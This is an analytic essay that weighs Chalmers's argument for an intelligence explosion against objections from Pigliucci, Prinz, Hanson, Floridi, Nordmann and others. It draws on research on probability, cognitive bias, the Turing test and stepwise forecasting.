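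When Chalmers sets out the argument, he gives no such figure for AI+ or AI++, or for the chance of a defeater on the way to them. He says only that it is "far from obvious that there will be defeaters". This is compatible with a wide range of probabilities, since a defeater could be 70% likely without being obvious. He concludes that we should take the singularity hypothesis very seriously, which does not commit him to thinking it probable.

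### Pigliucci's objections and Brown's reply

Before the paper appeared, Chalmers presented the argument in a talk at the City University of New York. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci was in the audience, and in 2009 he published a hostile account of it. He thought Chalmers began with the growth of computing power and extended that trend to a future intelligence explosion. Pigliucci objected that extending a trend is a poor way to make predictions unless we understand what causes the trend, and that in the case of intelligence we do not.

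Another philosopher in the audience, Richard Brown, replied in *The Singularity, Again* that the argument does not depend on any such trend. In Brown's account, it starts from the evolutionary argument that people can build human-level AI. If they use an extendible method, such as guided artificial evolution, they can improve the result in small steps until they reach AI+, which would be better than people at designing AI. Pigliucci recalled Chalmers using the word "extrapolation" several times, but Brown could not remember whether Chalmers had used it.

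The published paper supports Brown on the main point, since Chalmers rejects hardware trends as a guide to when AI will arrive. But he does rely on other trends. He accepts the extension premise partly because new computing products soon become obsolete, and he expects brain emulation partly because people keep getting better at simulating biological systems. Pigliucci's warning still applies to these trends, and it most weakens the claim that each step will follow within decades.

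Pigliucci's second complaint was that Chalmers gave no positive reasons for his premises. According to Pigliucci, Chalmers said that if AI is possible, there is no reason to doubt that AI+ is possible too, then treated AI+ as likely and left his critics to prove him wrong. Moving from "possible" to "likely" in this way would be a serious mistake, because having no reason to doubt something shows at most that it is epistemically possible.

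The published paper contains an argument for every premise, so the complaint no longer holds in that form. But Chalmers still relies in places on the absence of contrary evidence. For example, he says there is little reason to think that human thought is close to the limits set by physics, and that progress in simulating biological systems does not seem to have a limit. He also accepts that opponents have to say which obstacle they expect, and that supporters have to argue that there will be no obstacles or defeaters. He offers a "prima facie" case against structural and correlation obstacles, one that is reasonable at first sight but that further evidence could overturn. He does much less to show that there will be no defeaters. This would be a serious gap if he were arguing for an unconditional forecast, but his conclusion does not require him to rule defeaters out.

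Pigliucci also said that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that when people asked about intelligence he replaced it with an unspecified quantity called G. The paper defines all three terms by comparison with human beings and mice, and it explains G. Instead of assuming that there is one thing called intelligence, Chalmers assumes two abilities:

- G is any mental ability for which an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. Programming might be an example.
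- H is an ability we care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning, which can always be raised a little by a large enough increase in G.

If people can create a system with more G than they have, then G will explode absent defeaters, and H will rise with it. This version also partly answers an objection that Brown heard from the philosopher Ned Block at a later seminar on the paper. Block suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that would not explode. Chalmers's revised argument does not need every trick to explode, as long as one improves itself and some of the others depend on it.

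Defining G does not show that any real ability fits the definition. Chalmers calls it a substantive open question how closely different mental abilities rise together. He also points out that if the original argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with our ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent. This is reasonable, but those judgements come from comparing people and animals, and they may not help us compare one AI+ with another. Pigliucci was right that measurement is a difficulty, but wrong to think that the argument could not address it.

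Pigliucci's best-known complaint is about the clause "absent defeaters". He recalled that when someone asked what a defeater was, Chalmers named almost anything that people or nature might put in the way of AI. If so, the argument amounts to a tautology, since its conclusion is only that there will be AI++ unless something prevents it.

Chalmers agrees that the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that would prevent a singularity, so he defines the term more narrowly. The statement that a car will reach Edinburgh tonight "unless something prevents it" is true even of a car with no engine, because the missing engine would prevent it, but the statement that it will get there "unless the driver turns back or the police close the road" is false of that car. Chalmers's conclusion resembles the second statement, since it would be false if AI+ systems lacked the ability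 to design anything much better than themselves. The triviality objection therefore fails against the published definition, except where a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a lack of ability.

### Prinz on extinction

At the seminar that Brown describes, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that human extinction is more likely than a singularity. His examples included an alien attack, a global pandemic, a scientific experiment gone wrong, and a depressed teenager with a miniature nuclear weapon. A reader of Brown's account asked whether these were simply defeaters. Brown agreed that they were, but he thought Prinz considered them much more likely than a singularity, whereas Chalmers mentioned them as exceptions.

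Chalmers answered the published version of this objection with "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. This reply is consistent but concedes a lot. A singularity and extinction before it cannot both happen, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. If extinction is more likely, the probability of a singularity must be below one half.

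The earlier illustrative figures show how both philosophers could be right. If the 70% chance of a defeater consists of a 50% chance of extinction and a 20% chance that people or machines choose not to go on, extinction is more likely than AI++, at 50% against 28.5%, as Prinz claims. The probability of AI++ absent defeaters is still 95%. We would need estimates of the risks from pandemics, weapons and other dangers to settle whether extinction is more likely, and Chalmers's three premises don't provide them.

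Prinz (2013) also made a more unusual argument in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, where he wrote that Chalmers's reasoning "proves both too much and too little". He argued that if the reasoning were right, we should conclude that the singularity already exists. This part of his argument relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If a singularity is likely, there will be superintelligent beings who create simulated worlds, and simulated people will greatly outnumber the rest, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would not want us to build an AI++ that could threaten them, so they will probably destroy us first.

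Chalmers has some sympathy with the simulation argument but doubts that our creators would destroy us, as Prinz suggests. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of simulations at once without watching them, much as scientists leave a program running overnight and collect the statistics in the morning. An AI++ inside an unwatched simulation would pose little danger to them, especially if they could stop anything from leaking out. Both men are speculating about how such beings would behave. But even if Prinz is right, our destruction would be a defeater, so Chalmers's conditional conclusion could still be true.

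### Hanson's objection that the conclusion is too weak

Hanson accepts the conclusion but thinks it is hardly worth arguing for. As Chalmers summarises the objection, intelligence is already growing from other causes, which would eventually lead to AI++ by themselves. These include the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade, and the growth of culture and the economy. According to Awret, Hanson thinks the abilities that matter are collective ones rather than those of any single person or machine.

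Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the time limit. At three points per decade, IQ scores would rise by 90 points in three hundred years. That might take people to AI+ level, but it would not put them as far above us as we are above mice. Hanson thought civilisation had needed about a hundred thousand years to make progress on that scale, and Chalmers complained that Hanson gave no argument for expecting that much progress again within a few centuries.

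Chalmers was wrong to say that there was no argument, because Hanson offered one based on earlier changes in the speed of growth. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every hundred thousand years while people foraged, and about every thousand years once they farmed. Over the last century, the world economy doubled about every fifteen years. If growth speeds up again by a similar factor, the economy will double every few months or less. However, two earlier accelerations are weak evidence for a third, and growth in population or wealth may not be growth in intelligence.

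The exchange also shows a drawback of Chalmers's cautious deadlines. The longer the period he allows, the more easily other kinds of progress could produce superintelligence within it, and the less informative his conclusion is about machines that design better machines. His claim that AI++ will follow within decades of AI is more distinctive. A steady rise in IQ scores would not lead us to expect that, although a new economic acceleration of the kind Hanson describes might.

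### Why a delay is not yet a defeater

According to Awret, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" in his commentary. This system, with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, would either prevent a singularity for ever or delay it until people understood how to bring one about safely. If the permanent version worked, it would be a motivational defeater, because people would have deliberately prevented AI++. The temporary version would only delay AI++.

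The same applies to a company that stops training its most capable models for a few weeks because it does not trust its safeguards. The company could continue but chooses not to, so the obstacle is motivational. But Chalmers allows centuries for the arrival of AI and decades for each step after that, and a few weeks make almost no difference to either. Other companies may also carry on in the meantime. An obstacle defeats his prediction of AI++ only if it lasts for the whole period and stops everyone who would otherwise succeed.

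Whether a delay matters therefore depends on the forecast's deadline. A two-year pause could falsify a forecast that AI+ will exist by the end of next year without affecting a forecast for the next three centuries. Repeated pauses might also make a lasting ban seem more likely by showing that developers are willing to stop, but the pauses would then be evidence for a future defeater rather than defeaters themselves.

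Chalmers doubted that an AI Nanny would even cause a delay. It would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, someone would probably have built an ordinary AI one level more intelligent. He thought that an enormous, coordinated worldwide project might avoid this problem, but that a single breakaway group could ruin it.

### Where the commentators stood

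In his reply, Chalmers sorted the 26 commentaries on his paper by their attitude to the singularity. His approximate figures account for 25 of them.

| Attitude to the singularity | Commentaries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consider it likely | 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil |
| Lean towards it, or discuss it sympathetically | about 11 | Dainton, Goertzel |
| Mildly sceptical, without quite denying that it will happen | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
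| Wholeheartedly sceptical | about 7 | Bringsjord, Greenfield, McDermott, Plotnitsky |

These groups leave out only Brown's commentary, which is mainly about consciousness. The figures are not a survey of expert opinion. Awret, who edited the collection, invited some contributors and accepted submissions from others, and people who find the singularity interesting are more likely to write about it. Only about twelve of the articles focused on whether there would be a singularity or human-level AI at all. An author who sympathetically discusses what might happen after a singularity does not necessarily expect one.

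Of the four who thought a singularity likely, two had reasons quite different from Chalmers's. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable, because the universe must eventually collapse and only artificial intelligence could guide the collapse in the way those laws require. If he were right, no defeater could prevent a singularity permanently. Chalmers expected most physicists to question Tipler's assumptions, and added that guiding the collapse might not require more than human-level intelligence. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that his designs for self-improving programs, called Gödel machines, were well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers was cautious about this because working versions lagged far behind the theory.

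Chalmers hoped that anyone who rejected the singularity would say which premise was false. He thought that only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky, engaged with his arguments in detail. Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen that it would lack a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn that it would lack culture. Chalmers answered that his arguments apply just as well to AI with human-level understanding, and that engineers could give a machine a body and surround it with other intelligent systems.

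The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds to design anything more intelligent. Chalmers replied that emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning might all succeed without it. According to Awret, Aleksander also suggested that gains in intelligence might bring diminishing gains in the ability to design machines. But Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he considered crucial.

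## The objection that a bare possibility is passed off as a forecast

Chalmers asked anyone who rejects the singularity to say which of his premises is false. Some critics see no need to, because they think its supporters are presenting a mere possibility as a forecast. Luciano Floridi makes this complaint about people he calls Singularitarians in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015). Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that people now living must either prevent it or make sure it is benign. Floridi also criticises "AItheists", who hold that computers can never think.

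The two groups argue about "true AI", by which Floridi means a machine with a mind, like HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His target is broader than Good's argument, since a superintelligence could exist without any machine having designed a better one.

### Floridi's three charges

One form of the objection concerns conditional statements. Floridi accepts that people would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but adds that they would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. Both statements can be true when there is almost no chance of either event. A speaker who offers only the conditional has given no reason to worry, though listeners may assume that the event is likely, as they often do when they hear "might".

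Another charge, from Floridi, is that Singularitarians benefit from an ambiguity in the word "could". Someone who already feels unwell can say "I could be sick tomorrow" or "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being". Neither sentence contains a contradiction, but only the first has evidence behind it. He thinks "a superintelligence could develop" resembles the butterfly sentence, and that Singularitarians benefit when people hear it like the one about illness. He also imagines that a relative you have never heard of has just died and left you ten million dollars, which is logically possible but which nobody takes into account when planning their spending. In 2022 he restated the argument by contrasting the earthquake that could happen to someone living in Japan with the possibility that you are the first immortal human being.

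These examples are improbable for different reasons. Unknown relatives do sometimes leave people money, but so rarely that we dismiss the idea. We have no record of how often people turn out to be butterflies, and it is hard to say what evidence would settle the matter. An intelligence explosion differs from both because there are no earlier cases to count, but people can look for evidence about each step, for instance by checking whether machines are getting better at designing machines. Floridi's examples show that the absence of a contradiction is no reason to expect something, but they leave open which example an intelligence explosion most resembles.

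Floridi calls superintelligence a "mere logical possibility", by which he means that, as far as we know, it involves no contradiction. This shows only that superintelligence is conceivable, not that it is logically possible, since there may be a contradiction that nobody has noticed. The slip does not weaken his objection, because if supporters have not established even logical possibility, they are further still from establishing a forecast.

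The remaining charge concerns trends. Floridi says that Singularitarians like to cite Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He answers with a joke from The Economist. The average American turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 pounds in 2014. If the trend continues, turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years, and within 6,000 years they will dwarf the planet. The arithmetic is sound, because growth from 13.2 to 30 pounds in 85 years means a doubling about every 72 years, and the 83 doublings that fit in 6,000 years would make one turkey heavier than the Earth.

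Floridi's point is that growth which looks exponential may follow an S-shaped curve that flattens out. The standard example is the logistic curve,

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the curve is almost the same as the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). The percentage by which it falls short of that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, it is only 1% lower, and few real measurements are precise enough to reveal the difference.

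An early trend therefore cannot show that there is no ceiling, or that the ceiling is near. With turkeys we have other evidence, because we know roughly how much weight a bird's legs and heart can support. To use the comparison against an intelligence explosion, a critic would need similar evidence that machine intelligence will level off before it gets far beyond ours. A ceiling far above the human level, such as one set by physics, would still leave room for an explosion.

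### Who makes the mistake

These charges do not fit Good or Chalmers well. Good supported his "if" with a separate estimate of the chance that people would build the first machine. Chalmers argued for his premises and rejected hardware trends as a guide to dates. Floridi does not discuss either of them in the 2015 article. He names Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as believers, and quotes a tweet in which Musk calls AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes", where "potentially" is compatible with almost any probability.

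A better example appeared after Floridi had made similar points in the Financial Times. The Next Web's *Just because robots can't enslave us today doesn't mean A.I. will be safe forever* (2016), a hostile reply to his column, argues that something that has not happened yet may still happen. That is true, and it applies equally to the butterfly. The reply then appeals to the "unrelenting logic of Moore's Law" and concludes that the danger is just common sense. Within a few lines, it moves from a claim that nobody has ruled out to one that only the ignorant or naive would doubt, and its only evidence for the stronger claim is a trend in transistors.

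So some people do make the mistake, but showing that a newspaper column or a tweet rests on a bare possibility does not refute a more careful argument for the same conclusion.

### Nordmann's "if and then" and Roache's reply

Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) made a similar charge about conditionals before Floridi did, in the ethics of nanotechnology. It describes sentences that begin with a merely possible technology and end with a consequence presented as needing attention now, by which point the "if" has been dropped. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

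Nordmann's clearest example concerns research on ageing. Someone might reasonably say that if people were ever able to stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. This makes it a moral fault to doubt that the treatment will exist, which the original statement left open. He finds the same pattern in the proposal that, if machine intelligence leads to increasingly autonomous machines, people need to adjust criminal law to hold them responsible.

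Some conditionals about the future do not mislead in this way. Nordmann contrasts his examples with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current warming trends continue. That warning led people to ask whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them, rather than to write an ethics of underwater life.

Nordmann also objects to a 2006 passage by Nick Bostrom that is closer to the subject of an intelligence explosion. Bostrom wrote that assuming that AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, seems at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He added that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that "could well turn out to be false", and that it is therefore important to consider that people might build intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann reads Bostrom as inferring equal probability from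 a lack of certainty.

This reading is a little too strong, because Bostrom gives no figure and recommends only that people consider the possibility. But someone could confidently reject "impossible or thousands of years away" and still expect nothing before the year 2500, whereas Bostrom's next sentence is about 2050. He needs a reason for shortening the period from thousands of years to about fifty, and the quoted passage does not provide one. The phrase "could well" also implies a substantial probability, and the passage does not give a basis for it.

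Nordmann shares Floridi's suspicion of trends, and his main example is an interface that lets paralysed patients spell out words on a computer by concentrating. In 2002 patients could transmit 2 bits per minute, and by 2006 they could transmit 40, or about five letters. Nordmann reports that the draft minutes of a workshop suggested such communication might be as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

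With only two measurements, it is unclear what "a similar rate" means. If the speed rises by 38 bits every four years, it reaches 173 bits per minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. If it multiplies by twenty every four years, it reaches 1.4 million bits per minute, far faster than anyone can talk. Both calculations fit the same data, so a forecast has to rest on knowledge of what limits the speed. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Nordmann names one such limit, which is that patients must concentrate hard to send each bit. He also notes that Moore's Law held partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. A technology may not follow the same curve if its developers have no such plan or if money cannot solve its difficulties.

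In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, science would progress without ethical guidance, and some of the most important projects in ethics would be off limits. She thought people should concentrate on what is most valuable rather than on what is current or most likely. She pointed out that a cost-benefit analysis can recommend preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

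Nordmann complains that ethicists spend too much attention on remote possibilities and that they make those possibilities look more probable than the evidence warrants. Roache's reply defends speculation against the first complaint. She acknowledged the second but set it aside, saying that it was not by itself a compelling case against speculation. That is correct, since an ethicist can discuss an improbable scenario and say clearly that it is improbable. But the complaint remains unanswered when the ethicist does not say so. Her argument from cost-benefit analysis makes it more important to state probabilities honestly, because the calculation multiplies the cost of an outcome by its probability, and an inflated probability inflates the result.

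Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, cite Roache and answer that attention given to one scenario is unavailable for others. They also ask ethicists and scientists to debate the quality of promises about technology, and observe that hardly any institution holds people to account for them. For example, they note that enthusiasts expect new medical devices to detect many more diseases, but that extra measurements do not improve diagnosis unless doctors know how those measurements are connected to disease. Checking what else would have to be true for a promise to come true can lower or raise the probability assigned to it, and is more useful than a general rule against speculation.

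### Whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely

In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), Dennett suggests why people might accept a bare possibility so readily. He compares the singularity to urban legends, which spread because they combine some scientific plausibility with a punch line that makes people shudder. The plausible part is "Well, in principle I guess it's possible!" and the punch line is that robots would rule us. He adds that famous believers, including Chalmers, make the story more persuasive.

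Dennett's diagnosis explains why people repeat the idea, but a true story can spread for the same reasons as a false one. Someone who believes in an earthquake risk only because of a frightening film might still live on a fault line. The diagnosis would matter more if it showed that people's probabilities are too high. Psychologists have tested a similar claim by asking whether imagining an event makes people judge it more likely.

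In one of the two experiments in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Being asked to imagine a result is no evidence about how people will vote, so the instruction should not have affected the students' predictions.

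In the other experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but imagining a good season had no such effect on predictions of the team's win-loss record. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined event made the same predictions as students who only imagined it.

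Carroll attributes the results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested this by asking people whether certain letters appear more often in the first or third position of a word. Words are easier to recall by their first letter. In 2016 Ebersole and colleagues repeated the task with about 2,900 participants, who again favoured the first position by a moderate margin (half a standard deviation). This supports the idea that people confuse ease of recall with frequency, although the task did not involve imagining future events.

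The heuristic can also lead people to set the probability of the singularity too low. If people judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily, they should judge it less likely when they cannot. Films have made it easy to picture a robot uprising, but it is much harder to picture forty-nine generations of machines, each a little better at designing the next.

A second group of experiments concerns detail. The conjunction rule of probability says that

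P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every case in which both A and B are true is a case in which A is true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this rule. In their best-known example, participants read about Linda, a woman who sounds like a political activist. Many then judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. The explanation they offer is that a combination can match our picture of a person or situation better than one of its parts does.

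The participants probably didn't misunderstand the word "probability". *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment in which people only had to try to win $25 by betting on which sequence of colours would turn up when someone rolled a coloured die. One sequence was the same as another with an extra green roll at the front. The shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does, so it was the better bet, yet many people chose the longer one.

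*Conjunction Fallacy* recounts that Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 analysts who made forecasts for a living, recruited at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend relations in that year. Both groups gave low estimates, but the group that read about the invasion gave higher ones, even though relations could also have been suspended without an invasion.

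Each analyst saw only one statement, so none contradicted himself. Mention of the invasion may have reminded one group of a route to a suspension of diplomatic relations that the other group had not considered. In that case, the added detail was useful, and the other group's estimate was too low. But anyone who has thought of that route has to rate a suspension by any route at least as probable as a suspension by that one.

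Forecasts about AI can go wrong in the same way. "Superintelligence will exist by 2040" must be at least as probable as "a company will automate its research by 2035, and superintelligence will exist by 2040". The second may sound more convincing because it describes how superintelligence would come about. A reader who comes to expect superintelligence after reading such a scenario should ask whether it provided evidence that the steps are feasible or only made them easier to picture.

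A later preregistered replication with 1,032 participants found the conjunction effect again for Linda but not for a second character called James. None of these experiments involved forecasts about AI. Carroll's students were predicting an election and a football season, which happen regularly. We cannot tell from their answers whether a film or a detailed scenario raises anyone's probability of an intelligence explosion, or by how much. To test this directly, researchers could give some forecasters a scenario and others only a question about the same outcome, then compare their estimates. Even a large difference would show only that at least one group was wrong, and we would still need evidence about machines to find out which.

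### "Implausible" also needs evidence

Floridi concludes that true AI is logically possible but "utterly implausible", so he does not need a proof of impossibility like Bringsjord's. His 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* repeats this conclusion and compares the future of AI to a dark room in which people fear monsters when they should turn on the light to avoid the furniture. But calling true AI implausible is a claim about probability, and he has to support it just as his opponents have to support the claim that true AI is likely.

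Floridi says that it would be more reasonable to worry about extraterrestrials conquering the Earth than about superintelligence, which implies that superintelligence is less probable. By 2022 he was objecting even to experts who said "not yet", because he thought that superintelligence would never happen, as far as we know.

In his 2022 restatement, Floridi borrowed an example from Bertrand Russell, who imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody can disprove its existence, but it would be silly to believe in it. But we have evidence against the teapot, because teapots are made on Earth and somebody would have had to launch one. If a wealthy company announced that it was trying to put a teapot into orbit, the probability that one was there would rise. Many companies are trying to build more intelligent machines. They may fail, and Floridi warns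 against trusting people with financial reasons to predict success, but their efforts make the two cases different.

Floridi recalled a colleague arguing that we should take the singularity seriously because people had once wrongly thought flying was impossible. Floridi replied that the same reasoning would support anything, including human immortality. He is right that past mistakes of this kind do not show that any particular thing is possible. But he argues in a similar way when he lists failed predictions by experts, such as Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would be solved in two years. Experts have wrongly predicted failures as well as successes. Floridi's own list includes Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, who predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996.

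Floridi's main evidence in 2015 was that nobody had any idea how to begin building true AI, partly because people understand so little about the brain and their own intelligence. This is good evidence that true AI was not about to arrive, but weaker evidence about the next fifty or a hundred years, when someone might work out how to begin. The argument also depends on the assumption that engineers must understand intelligence before they can produce it, which Chalmers had already denied in his reply to Aleksander. In 2015 Dennett observed that the recent breakthroughs in AI had come largely from turning away from human thought processes and using powerful computers to find patterns in data.

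It is also unclear what Floridi means by "true" when he calls true AI implausible, since he agrees with Alan Turing that the question "Can a machine think?" is too meaningless to deserve discussion. If the question is meaningless, so is the claim that a thinking machine is implausible, because a claim must have a meaning before it can have a probability.

### The Turing test and the aubergine

Turing's alternative was a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to be close to passing the test within five years. Floridi, who hates aubergine, offered to eat a plateful if a program won the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, before 16 July 2018. He called this a safe bet because the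 judges had so far awarded only consolation prizes, to programs he regarded as modern versions of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA.

No program won the gold medal in time, so Floridi did not have to eat the aubergine. Schmidt's five-year estimate was too optimistic, but the result is weak evidence about longer periods. Someone who put the chance of a winner at 5% a year would have given Floridi an 86% chance of being safe for three years (0.95³), and someone who put it at 0.1% a year would have given him 99.7%. The outcome was only about 1.16 times as likely on the second estimate as on the first.

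Floridi used the test as evidence about AI, as well as for a bet. The Next Web quotes his remark in the Financial Times column that "So far there has been no progress", and objects that one program had scored 107 out of 120 for the relevance, correctness and clarity of its answers. Scoring well on those qualities is different from convincing a judge that the program is human. In 2022 Floridi wrote that every program kept failing in the same way, with tricks from the 1960s, and he presented this as the state of AI then and for any realistically foreseeable future.

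Three years later, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a test close to Turing's design. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program for five minutes, then chose which one was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time, compared with 23% for ELIZA.

This refutes Floridi's forecast that programs would go on failing for the foreseeable future. It also undermines his use of the test as evidence that true AI is implausible, since one of the obstacles he cited is gone. And it weakens his argument from ignorance of the brain, because engineers built a program that passes without first understanding how human intelligence works.

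Passing the test does not show that GPT-4.5 has what Floridi calls intelligence. He compared it to a driving test, where failing shows that someone is not a safe driver but passing does not show that they are. Suppose someone gave a program, beforehand, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being truly intelligent and a 1 in 10 chance of passing. If a truly intelligent program would certainly pass, passing raises the chance that this one is intelligent tenfold, to 1 in 100, so the person should still doubt that it is. Floridi had also noticed, as a judge, that people often ask questions such as "Do you like ice cream?", whose answers reveal nothing. Most judges may be unable to do much better in a five-minute conversation.

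The result also does not affect his point about the word "could". A bare possibility was not evidence for superintelligence in 2015, and it still is not. But supporters can now cite things that machines have done, and critics have to consider whether those things make an intelligence explosion more likely. A program that can imitate a person in conversation, for example, cannot necessarily design a better program.

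Floridi's distinction between intelligence and performance matters less to that question than he suggests. He says that digital technologies outperform people at more and more tasks while being "no cleverer than a toaster", just as a dishwasher washes dishes without thinking. Dennett also describes AI systems as mindless, but he can imagine science done by people becoming a niche product, like hand-knitted sweaters. Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour, so his argument does not require machines to think in the sense that Floridi denies they do. Someone who accepts that mindless machines may surpass people at science needs a further reason to deny that they may surpass people at designing machines.

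## Putting probabilities on each step

One way to estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion is to divide the path to it into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. Good's 1965 forecast has two such steps. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also consider two in *Intelligence Explosion*, where they review the evidence that there is a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and, if people create it, a "good chance" that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.

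Two readers could agree with both claims but interpret these words very differently. One who takes "substantial" to mean 20% and "good" to mean 60% will put the probability of both at 12%. Another might take them to mean 60% and 90%, which gives 54%.

### Nielsen's three events

The physicist Michael Nielsen used numbers instead. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, takes three events from a 1993 essay by Vinge:

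- A: People build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: Those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon far exceed human beings.
- C: This transforms the world so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

Nielsen calls C the Singularity, so he uses the word for the consequences of an intelligence explosion. The explosion itself is B. Since C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does,

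P(C) = P(C | B) × P(B | A) × P(A)

He then asks which values a reasonable person could choose for each factor. A reasonable person, in his sense, is someone who admits how little anyone understands about the brain and machine intelligence.

| Factor | Widest reasonable range | More moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
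| C (the product) | 0.002 to 0.73 | 0.012 to 0.51 |

A sceptic who chooses the bottom of every wide range gets a probability of 0.2%, and an enthusiast who chooses the top gets 73%. Nielsen regards both as extreme positions. The probability of the explosion alone doesn't include the last factor, so its wide range is 1% to 81%.

Nielsen bases his limits on research into overconfidence. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word spelled it correctly only 80% of the time. He argues that someone who puts P(A) at 0.01 is claiming an insight into human thought that nobody yet has. He thinks someone who puts it at 0.99 is ignoring undiscovered obstacles and the chance, which he estimates at a few per cent or more, that civilisation will suffer a major setback within the century.

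A reader of his post objected, with Russell's teapot in mind, that this method would give a non-negligible probability to any teacup in the sky because we lack information. Nielsen replied that we know enough about space missions, such as their tight weight limits, to give a teapot orbiting Saturn a very low probability. He thinks we do not know enough about AI to do the same for A or B.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disagrees about B in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He is willing to assume that machines may approach human intelligence, but he considers it an extraordinary claim that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate through several factors of ten. He thinks this claim deserves a low probability until someone produces strong evidence for it, and that putting P(B | A) below 0.1 requires no special insight.

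Nielsen and Thorstad therefore disagree about where to start when evidence is scarce. Nielsen starts near the middle and treats any move towards 0 or 1 as a claim to knowledge. This is hard to defend as a general rule, because the starting probability depends on how we describe the alternatives. If the alternatives are that B happens or it does not, each gets one half. If they are that intelligence levels off, grows steadily, grows ever faster for a while, or grows ever faster until it far exceeds ours, each gets one quarter. Thorstad's rule has a similar weakness, since people disagree about which claims are extraordinary. Neither rule can replace evidence about how machine intelligence grows.

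Nielsen sets a 100-year deadline for both A and the Singularity. If the first human-level computer appears in year 99, B and C have only one year left to occur. Someone who gives B a 0.9 probability of following A "sooner or later" should therefore use a lower figure in the formula.

### How the number of steps changes the answer

Another reader proposed an extra step between B and C. The superintelligent machines might lose interest in humanity and withdraw into virtual worlds of their own, so C also requires that they care about the physical world. Nielsen replied that adding this step, B′, changes nothing, because

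P(C | B) = P(C | B′) × P(B′ | B)

This is true of anyone whose probabilities are consistent, but the reader pointed out that it is not true of Nielsen's ranges. Nielsen had allowed 0.2 to 0.9 for this stretch of the path. If each of the two new factors can also lie between 0.2 and 0.9, their product can lie between 0.04 and 0.81. The sceptic's final figure then falls from one in 500 to one in 2,500 without any new evidence about machines.

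The effect grows quickly with the number of steps.

| Probability of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
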